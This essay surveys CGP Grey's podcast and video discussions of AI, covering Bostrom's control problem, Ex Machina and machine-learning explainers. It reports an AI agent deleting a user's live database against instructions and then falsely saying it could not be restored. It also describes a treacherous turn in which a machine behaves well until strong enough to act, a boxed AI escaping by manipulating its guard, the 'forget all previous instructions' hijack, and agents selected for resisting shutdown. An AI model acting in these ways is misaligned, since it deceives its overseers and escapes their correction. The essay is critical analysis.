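Grey concluded that the control problem is unsolvable almost by definition, because nobody can control something cleverer than themselves. Bostrom doesn't go that far, and he spends several chapters on ways to give a machine good goals. A machine that shared human goals wouldn't need to be confined. Grey's argument rules out this approach only if it is also impossible to get the goals right, and he showed only that this is hard.

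Haran said he was less naturally drawn to such worries, but that everything Grey said made sense. He asked how worried Grey really was, and Grey again compared AI with asteroids. Grey would vote to fund a defence against asteroids, but didn't feel that the work had to start today. AI felt to him like a problem for his own lifetime, and he could see no defence to fund.

### Twenty thousand years in one night

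Grey was troubled even by the prospect of successfully confining a superintelligent machine. If it were conscious and thought very fast, the wait between questions might feel like thousands of years, and he said this looked to him like slavery. Haran objected that intelligence and consciousness are different. Search engines had become much better at understanding questions, but he didn't think they had come any closer to being conscious. Grey agreed about search engines. But if a machine said it was suffering, without being programmed to say so, he would be inclined to believe it, though he would also wonder whether this was a trick to escape.

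Haran had more trouble with the simulated brain. If someone copied his brain exactly and switched the copy on, he would have to accept that it was conscious or claim that there was something magical about him. Grey believed the copy would be conscious, but he suggested a third possibility, that biology might have some undiscovered property that software lacks.

Haran then asked Grey to describe in detail how humanity ends. Grey thought the most likely way was by accident. Builders who dig foundations don't hate the ants and worms they crush, and a machine that needed oxygen atoms for its rockets might take them without considering that people need them to breathe. He thought people would be lucky to die this way compared with the worst case, a machine that hates them. As an example of that, he recommended Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer built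 for war keeps a few survivors alive to torture them.

The episode's title comes from his account of how such hatred might start. Somebody leaves a program running overnight, and it becomes conscious, spends what feels like 20,000 years alone, and is insane and vengeful by morning. Grey called this "extraordinarily unlikely". A mind would have to run about 22 million times as fast as a human one to fit 20,000 years into an eight-hour night. That figure has some basis, since Bostrom notes that a processor ticks roughly ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but the computer would have to update an entire brain at every tick or faster.

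Grey thought the worry about enslaved machines was his own addition, but Bostrom discusses a version of it. In what Bostrom calls "mind crime", a machine might create conscious simulated people in the course of its work and then harm or delete them.

### The advice to start at chapter 8

When Haran asked whether he should read *Superintelligence*, Grey recommended it but said he had kept wondering whether its author, Nick Bostrom, was a genius or "just a raving lunatic", and hadn't entirely decided. He advised anyone who already accepts that AI is possible to start at chapter 8. In 2018 he animated Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which portrays ageing as a dragon that people have learned to tolerate but could kill.

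In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the Default Outcome Doom?", Bostrom combines three claims. First, the first superintelligent machine might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could determine the future alone. Second, its goals needn't resemble human ones, since almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and a simple goal is easier to program than human welfare. Third, nearly every goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stay switched on. People use resources, are made of useful atoms, and might try to switch the machine off, so it could have good reasons to get rid of them even without any hostility.

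Laboratory tests may not reveal the danger. Whatever its goals are, a machine has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, so a dangerous machine would look the same as a safe one until it was strong enough to act. Bostrom calls that moment the treacherous turn. The argument is also a reply to Haran's suggestion about the power supply, because people won't cut the power if they see no sign of trouble.

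The drawback of Grey's shortcut is that critics attack the claims about goals, which Bostrom defends in chapter 7. Cegłowski argued that a complicated mind will probably have complicated motives. His example was a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when it learns that its purpose is to pass the butter. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity might likewise lose interest in its assigned goal and write poems about paperclips instead of making them.

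Cegłowski's objection is a reasonable doubt about machines that pursue one simple goal forever, but Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require a simple goal. People have very complicated motives, including the desire to write poetry, and they still build cities on top of ants. The objection would be reassuring only if a machine's complicated motives included some concern for humans, and complexity alone doesn't provide that.

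### *Ex Machina*

The hosts returned to the machine in the box on 17 September 2016, when they reviewed *Ex Machina* (2015) in an episode transcribed in Podpedia's *H.I. No. 69*. In the film, the billionaire Nathan invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to a remote house to judge whether a robot, Ava, is truly intelligent. Ava flirts with Caleb through a glass wall and asks him for help. He disables the locks, Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked inside.

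Both hosts liked *Ex Machina*, Haran more so the second time. Grey's first note on the film was about Nathan's house, and Haran accused him of preferring the film to *Her*, another film about a man and a female AI, mainly because he wanted the house.

Grey and Haran disagreed about Caleb. Grey thought he was a sucker from the second conversation onwards and found him hard to sympathise with. Grey kept reminding himself that Ava wasn't a woman, and pictured a "super intelligent crab" behind the glass, with thoughts and perhaps feelings, but motives nobody could know. Haran thought this was unfair to the film, because Caleb asks Nathan early on why he gave the robot a sexuality, and they discuss the flirting openly. Caleb knows what is happening and falls for it anyway, as most viewers do. Haran also suspected that Ava felt nothing for Caleb, but kept hoping for the love story.

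Haran's reading is more useful for thinking about the box. In 2015 Haran had relied on knowing that he mustn't connect the machine, but in the film, knowing doesn't help Caleb. Grey admired the film for never showing Ava to be a godlike intelligence. The plot works if she is about as clever as a person and very good at reading faces. A film can't prove anything about real machines, but this story is easier to believe than the one Grey told in 2015 because it doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence. Grey still thought he would do better than most people as the guard, and still assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would beat him. He wouldn't tell Haran his weaknesses because, he said, the machines would be listening to every podcast.

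Nathan's earlier robots also disturbed Grey. In one brief shot, a robot beats on a locked door until its arms break off. Grey said that if these robots were conscious, however alien, Nathan was committing murder each time he replaced one. He agreed with Nathan that someone was bound to build such robots, and could see no good way to do the experiments.

Grey also considered machines that enjoy captivity. He imagined a conscious toaster that loves making toast and feels nothing between slices, and decided that a world with such toasters is better than one without them because it contains more happiness and no more suffering. He then accepted that the same must be true of a contented Ava, though it felt wrong to him. Haran said it felt wrong because the maker of a happy servant has made the choice in advance, whereas people admire a parent who dies for a child because the parent chose to. He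 added that Grey couldn't say this because Grey doesn't believe in free will. Haran considered a toaster a slave if it was conscious and aware of other options. Grey replied that happiness requires some consciousness, so consciousness in a happy machine is a bonus.

Haran's complaint can hold even if nobody's choices are free, because one can object to a person who designs another mind's desires for his own convenience.

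### "How Machines Learn"

In December 2017, Grey released the video "How Machines Learn" along with a short "footnote" video. The main video explains how engineers can make a program they don't understand, without discussing doomsday. MetaFilter's *May the bots have mercy on us all* (2017) takes its title from the last line of the footnote.

Grey says some jobs are too complicated for handwritten rules, according to the subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for language learners. He mentions spotting fraud among countless payments and guessing the most a passenger will pay for an airline seat. He then works through the example of a bot that can tell a photo of a bee from a picture of the number three. Any child can tell them apart, but nobody can write down exactly how.

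So the engineer makes two simpler bots. Builder bot makes "student" bots by wiring them together almost at random. Teacher bot can't recognise bees either, but it can test the students using photos and an answer key. The students do terribly. Builder bot keeps the best ones, discards the rest, and makes new copies with random changes. With thousands of students, a million questions and as many rounds as necessary, the scores slowly rise until one student can sort photos it has never seen. Nobody can say how it does this, because its wiring comes from a huge number of random changes that happened to help.

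The resulting bot is good only at what the test covered. If the photos are upside down, it may fail, or confidently identify a bee where there isn't one. The engineer can fix this only by making the test longer, with more of the questions the bots get wrong. Grey says this is why companies are so eager to collect data. When a website asks visitors to prove they are human by picking out objects in pictures, their answers can become part of such a test. He hints that the many questions about roads are for self-driving cars.

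Some tests don't need an answer key. For example, a video site can give each student bot a group of users and score it by how long they keep watching. The site uses the winning bot because it did slightly better than the last one. Nobody can fully explain the bot's recommendations, but people did choose what to measure. This is a small, everyday version of the problem with instructions that Grey had described to Haran, since the site asked for watch time and got whatever produces it. His advice in 2017 was much calmer, though. He said that we can only guide these machines through the tests we make, and that we need to get comfortable with that.

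Statistician Roger Peng praised the video in *How Do Machines Learn?* (Peng, 2017) but found its cute robots disconcerting in a way he couldn't quite explain. Grey may have intended this, since he calls the students' warehouse a slaughterhouse and, in the footnote, hopes the bots will have mercy on us after what we have put them through.

### Turning the dials

The footnote corrects the main video's account of how machines learn. Breeding bots is a real technique, and Grey chose it because it is easy to show, but the leading systems of 2017 were neural networks, which learn differently. In the footnote, whose subtitles are also on VoiceTube, he replaces the warehouse with a single student. Each connection in the student's head has a dial that sets its strength. After every photo, a "dial adjustment bot" turns each dial a little in whichever direction brings the answer closer to the right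 one.

A program with one dial can show the difference. Suppose it estimates taxi fares by multiplying the miles by the dial's setting. A two-mile ride cost $10, so the dial should be at 5. It starts at 1, which gives an estimate of $2.

| | Selection among random copies | Stepwise adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Tries 0.4, 0.9, 1.7 and 2.3; keeps 2.3 | $8 too low, so the dial goes up by 1.6, to 2.6 |
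| Round 2 | Tries 1.6, 2.0, 2.9 and 3.5; keeps 3.5 | $4.80 too low, so the dial goes up by 0.96, to 3.56 |
| New guess | $7.00 | $7.12 |
| Tests used | 8 | 2 |

The adjustment in the right-hand column is the error times the two miles times a step size of 0.1. Selection has to try several settings to find out which way is better, but the error shows which way to turn the dial and roughly how far. This difference matters far more when there are more dials. With ten dials, only about one random copy in a thousand would change them all in the right direction. A copy can improve without getting every dial right, but many of its good and bad changes cancel out, whereas calculus gives the direction for every dial at once.

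Grey adds that the dials, the numbers a program adjusts as it learns, have to suit all the questions together. Suppose a two-mile ride costs $10 and a four-mile ride costs $18. If the program has only one dial, for the rate per mile, it can't match both fares, and the setting with the least squared error is $4.60. With a second dial for a fixed charge, it can match both exactly, at $2 plus $4 a mile.

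Anyone can read those two dials and see what the program has learned. Grey speaks of a hundred thousand dials, and image-recognition networks of the time commonly had tens of millions. Engineers know exactly how they adjusted each one, so the process is much less haphazard than the main video suggests. But Grey's main point still holds, because they can't read the finished settings as they could read a fare table.

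The most famous neural networks of those years belonged to AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) puts the audience at more than 200 million and describes the victory as a milestone that people had considered a decade away. The engineers had first adjusted AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of strong human players. They then had it play against itself and adjusted the networks to favour the moves that won. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand, and some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone.

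AlphaZero bears out Grey's 2014 claim that some bots can learn from a goal without examples of how to reach it, but it is much weaker support for what he told Haran in 2015. AlphaGo could only play Go, and its superhuman skill gave it no way to act outside the game. The rules of Go also provide a perfect test of who has won, but there is no such test of whether a machine has done what people wanted, and Grey doubted that people could agree on one.

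## AI art, ChatGPT and the danger of AI on Cortex

When Grey told people that AI threatened the human race, they tended to find the idea silly. He would then ask what a computer could never do, and creativity was often near the top of their list. In 2022 he could finally point to programs that turned a typed sentence into a picture, such as OpenAI's DALL-E and its rival Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download.

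Grey discussed both with Myke Hurley that September in the Cortex episode *The Ethics of AI Art*. He started with DALL-E's pictures of Kermit the Frog in various films. One put Kermit in *Spirited Away* and copied the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki so well that Hurley said it looked like part of the film. Grey thought such programs would very quickly destroy the stock photography business, because customers could describe the picture they needed instead of searching for one. He said he would be terrified if he were a graphic designer.

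Hurley didn't like any of it. One picture showed a film crew faking the moon landing, and he wondered how anyone would know what was true once such pictures took seconds to make. Companies were already offering to clone his voice so he wouldn't have to read his own advertisements. He worried about illustrators trying to earn a living, and pointed out that the programs depended on artists' work, since DALL-E couldn't imitate Miyazaki without being trained on his films. He imagined a world in which people stop making new things in 2045 and computers keep rearranging earlier work.

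Grey shared most of these fears but doubted that computers would only ever rearrange existing work. Critics had complained that DALL-E was bad at textures, and a couple of months later a new version was better at them. He expected the complaint about originality to become outdated too. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because originality may not improve gradually as textures do. But he was right about video. When people said the programs would never make it, he replied that a video is only a sequence of still images. By the time he and Hurley recorded again, about five weeks later, Meta and other companies had announced programs that made video.

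### Marionettes

Grey was most disturbed by what the programs did to artists who hadn't agreed to take part. Textual Inversion, a research project, could learn a style from a few pictures and apply it to anything, such as a corgi. Grey looked up one artist whose style the researchers had used and found that in their last post, several years old, the artist reported having stage four cancer. He conceded that there might be a reasonable explanation, but the researchers' note that the pictures were for non-commercial use only didn't reassure him.

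In the October 2022 Cortex episode *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All*, Grey said that AI makes "a marionette of everyone who's ever put out any kind of art". Both hosts cared whether the person being imitated had consented. Neither minded that the series *Obi-Wan Kenobi* had used software to recreate Darth Vader's voice, because the actor James Earl Jones had approved it. Grey objected to a demonstration he had seen of a voice assistant that imitated a famous actress without her knowledge. Neither host was troubled by imitations of Shakespeare and Leonardo da Vinci, but they couldn't say how long an artist must have been dead for imitation to be acceptable.

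Hurley cared most about the people who make things. He thought making art mattered at least as much as the result. In his view, copying the *Mona Lisa* by hand, even badly, teaches a person something about painting that typing a prompt doesn't. When a listener looked forward to asking AI for films that don't exist, Hurley couldn't think of anything worse.

Grey was never sure what people meant by "a fundamental part of our humanity", but his own work led him to a similar view. He had just abandoned a 20- or 30-minute video that he had already written and storyboarded, because it broke private rules that no viewer would have noticed. J. R. R. Tolkien likewise gave up a sequel to *The Lord of the Rings* after a few chapters. Grey thought that what artists refuse to make gives their work its character, and that a machine that makes Miyazaki films about anything would ruin Miyazaki's films for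 the people who love them.

Neither host believed that writing prompts would become the new art. Grey compared the idea to chess, where for a while a person advised by a computer could beat the best computers. He had always expected that the person would eventually add nothing.

Hurley's argument holds however good the pictures get, unlike the complaint that AI art is ugly. A program that paints quickly threatens the wages that let some people practise all day, but it doesn't stop anyone from painting for pleasure, just as chess programs haven't stopped people from playing chess. Hurley's argument is therefore stronger when it is about jobs, though he insisted that they weren't his main concern.

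### Three phases of doom

Grey thought the pictures were distracting people from large language models, machine-learning systems trained on text. He read out a puzzle in which a man looks at the most famous painting in a French museum, and the artist's name reminds him of a favourite cartoon character. The solver had to name the country that the object in the character's hand comes from. Hurley couldn't answer, but a model answered Japan, reasoning from the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo, then to the Ninja Turtle of that name and the turtle's sword.

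Grey was even more struck by an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Somebody gave it a list of 17 places and the connections between them, and asked for the shortest route from one to another. About half the time it found the best route or nearly the best. Grey confused this with the travelling salesman problem, the notoriously hard problem of finding the shortest tour of every city on a list. Finding the shortest route between two places is easy, and satnavs do it routinely. GPT-3's success is still surprising because it was built to continue text.

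Grey expected the harm to come in three phases, starting with confusion about what is true. Some listeners had objected that people could already fake pictures with Photoshop, and he answered that this takes skill and time, which limits the number of fakes. Without that limit, millions of messages would compete for attention, and the most convincing would spread whether or not they were true.

The second phase was economic, with language models taking over simple office work and then more advanced work. Grey knew the economists' reply that people always want more, so there is always more work to do, but he thought AI broke one of its assumptions. He didn't say which. The third phase was human extinction, because he thought machines that can replace most human work are close to machines that can do without people. He gave no reasons for that last step in the episode, and it depends on the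 arguments about goals and control that he had taken from Nick Bostrom.

Grey hoped that progress would level off, but researchers had told him it was barely beginning, because they could still come to work, try the first improvement they thought of, and find that it helped. When he asked Hurley how crazy all this sounded, Hurley said he didn't like it because it didn't sound crazy.

### ChatGPT and the coffee beans

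OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and both hosts had tried it by January 2023, when they recorded Cortex's *A Barometer of Twitter*. Grey, a former teacher, thought it was perfect for homework. A teacher with 200 essays to mark needs them in much the same format, so schools reward predictable writing, which ChatGPT was very good at producing.

People were already dismissing ChatGPT as a machine that only produces likely words. Grey said the same was true of many people, and Hurley agreed that some conversations felt like talking to the Facebook algorithm. But Hurley asked where anything new would come from if later models were trained on text generated by earlier ones. Grey replied that brains also reflect what they take in and still produce things we call new, and he saw no fundamental difference when a machine does the same.

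Hurley didn't think original thought was impossible for a machine, but nothing he had seen so far suggested a clear path to it. Grey then read out a story that ChatGPT had written for him on its first day. In the story, evil scientists combine several kinds of coffee bean into a monstrous "Frankenbean", and a boastful robusta bean saves everyone. Hurley enjoyed it, apart from the ending, and Grey thought the story showed that ChatGPT could already create something new.

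AlphaGo was already a better answer to Hurley's question than the coffee beans. A program can discover things that aren't in its examples if it has another way to tell when it has succeeded, and the rules of Go provide one. Mathematics has such a test too, and by 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no person had. The question is harder to answer for stories, where the only test is whether people like them.

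Hurley also dreaded ChatGPT less than DALL-E. He thought most people could write something similar to ChatGPT's output after an hour on Google, but couldn't paint like DALL-E after looking at a thousand pictures. Grey thought this was the wrong comparison. He said people should judge how much a technology will change things more by whether it makes something much faster or cheaper than by whether it does anything new. When Hurley objected that ChatGPT wasn't cheap to run, Grey replied that it was cheap to use.

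### Where they stood in 2024

The hosts then hardly discussed AI with each other until August 2024, when they recorded the anniversary episode of Cortex. Grey said the subject had come to feel like politics, because people had formed teams and were angriest with anyone who partly agreed with each one. Hurley got more furious messages about AI than about politics. He hadn't been able to bring himself to replay the 2022 episodes, and he didn't see why anyone should hold on to an opinion formed before ChatGPT.

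Grey's own view had softened in one respect. He still expected AI to replace people, but fewer than he had feared, partly because of public hostility to AI. He thought Disney could have replaced all its animators more easily in January 2023 than in January 2025.

The other reason was errors. Hurley had asked ChatGPT for articles about what Apple was doing in 2014. It found suitable ones, but every link contained a couple of invented characters, so none worked. Most people call this "hallucination", but Grey prefers "confabulation", which means stating invented things as fact. Hurley didn't expect the problem to be fixed soon, and he thought people would forgive such mistakes in each other but not in a computer.

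Hurley's moral objection had changed least. He was happy for a model to search his own notes or tidy a paragraph he had written, but he thought it was wrong to have one create something from nothing. The companies had built their models on other people's work without paying for it, called this fair use, and then charged for the results. His distinction is weak because the model that tidies his paragraph learned from the same unpaid work. He acknowledged this, and said only that he felt a little better about using a model that way.

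Grey paid more attention to the rate of improvement. He had long found ChatGPT's writing full of content but empty of meaning, like food with no nutritional value. Anthropic's Claude was the first model whose opinion he thought worth asking for. He used it to plan scenic three-hour drives and to improve small programs on his computer that had become too complicated for ChatGPT. The programming worked only because he could read a little Python, but he thought people who knew nothing about code would soon be able to do the same.

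They could within about a year. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI and accepting the code without really reading it, and Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year. By late 2026 coding agents often finished jobs that would take a professional a day or more. Grey didn't mention that someone who can't read code can't easily tell when it is wrong. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app this way when the AI agent deleted his live database, against his instructions, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it.

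Hurley hoped that AI would end up as one more tool that makes people better at what they do. Grey said he had never wanted Hurley to be right so much.

### A proof and a breakdown

Grey agreed with Hurley that confabulation was unsolvable, but for a more worrying reason. He said that several papers, which he didn't name, had formally proved that nobody can ever be certain what is happening inside such a system, or therefore rule out an honest mistake or deliberate deception.

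Mathematicians have a theorem of roughly this kind. Suppose a checker could read any program and correctly report whether that program will ever lie. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, lies if the checker reports that it is honest, and tells the truth if the checker reports that it lies. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

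The theorem rules out a checker that works on every possible program, but some programs can still be checked. One that accepts only ten questions, for example, is easy to test completely. A language model is hard to test in practice because it accepts so many prompts. If it recognises 100,000 different pieces of words, there are 10^100 possible prompts that are just 20 pieces long. So Grey was right that nobody could be certain about the models of 2024, but the theorem doesn't show that this must always be so. A model without a proof may also be wrong rarely enough to be useful.

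Grey made a similar claim about people who hijack chatbots by telling them to forget all previous instructions. He believed, though he wasn't sure, that mathematicians had shown ordinary software could never be fully safe from commands hidden in text. But programmers can reliably protect databases from this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model takes in instructions and everything else as one stream of text, so his worry is better founded for language models than for the software he compared them with.

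His other factual claim was that Anthropic had let two copies of Claude talk to each other and told them that a human was watching. He said one seemed to have a mental breakdown, and the other begged the human to "turn it off" because it was suffering. Grey was summarising, gave no title or date for his source, and left it unclear which copy was supposed to be suffering.

That story remains unconfirmed. Anthropic published conversations between copies of Claude in May 2025, nine months after the episode, but those tended to drift towards gratitude and spiritual bliss. People outside the company were also leaving copies of Claude to talk to each other in 2024, so Grey may have misremembered who ran the experiment. Even an accurate transcript wouldn't show that anything had suffered, because a model could imitate the many breakdowns in the human writing it was trained on. Grey didn't claim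 that it would. He told the story to people who call AI a tool like a calculator, and only wanted them to admit that something very different was going on.

### Smallpox

Grey said he was of two minds about the future. Part of him expected technology to keep changing as it always had, only faster. His other view, which he considered the serious one, was that there would come a point, which he did not date, beyond which nobody could usefully predict or plan. If he had to put odds on what would follow, he thought almost all the outcomes were "extraordinarily bad for the human species".

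Grey's main argument begins by comparing AI to biological weapons rather than nuclear ones. People who worry about AI often make the nuclear comparison, and Grey thought the film *Oppenheimer* might have doomed everyone by popularizing it. He called a nuclear bomb a very bad hammer, but one that stays where its makers put it, whereas a biological weapon can escape by itself and then change in ways they never expected. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Hurley had some sympathy for the nuclear comparison but thought Grey's was fantastic.

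Grey then set consciousness aside, repeating the comparison to germs he had used with Haran in 2015. Smallpox kills people without thinking, and a machine that acts as though it is thinking has the same effect on the world as one that really is. He therefore called the debate about machine minds "a pure distraction" when people are deciding what to do. This is consistent with his old worry about enslaved machines and his distress over the Claude story, because whether a machine suffers matters to how people should treat it but has little to do with whether it is dangerous.

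The last part of Grey's argument is about evolution. In his 2015 video "This Video Will Make You Angry", he had described ideas as germs that compete for space in people's heads. The ideas that spread and stick win, whether or not they are true or good for anyone. He thought the internet had intensified this competition by putting everyone's ideas in one place, and that people were now building the same kind of environment for computer programs that act partly on their own. Programs that last and reproduce would become more common without anyone intending it.

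An obvious objection is that companies choose which AI systems to keep and copy, whereas nobody breeds smallpox to be less harmful. A farmer who breeds from the calmest cattle gets calm cattle, so developers who keep the helpful and obedient systems should get more of those.

But people can select only for what they notice. Suppose a company runs a large number of AI agents, shuts some down every month, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. At first, one agent in a thousand behaves in a way that makes people reluctant to shut it down. Each month, 99 percent of these agents survive, compared with 90 percent of the others. After six years the two kinds are about equally common, though nobody wanted this and no agent planned it. The company could prevent it by looking for the trait and removing it. Grey's argument shows a pressure towards systems that persist, but leaves open whether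 people will resist it.

His own example also counts against him. Smallpox had been evolving for many centuries, yet people eradicated it by 1980 because it couldn't understand vaccines or plan around them. For AI to be worse than smallpox, it has to anticipate what people will do to stop it. Grey was right to leave consciousness out of his argument, but the argument still depends on how intelligent the machines become.

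According to PodSearch's *Cortex*, an index of the show's transcripts, none of the eight episode titles between that discussion and the show's tenth anniversary in 2025 mentions AI, and the later episodes are named after guests. Titles are a poor guide to an episode's topics, though, since the ChatGPT conversation was in "A Barometer of Twitter". Grey's new titles for "Humans Need Not Apply" suggest that he still worries about jobs.
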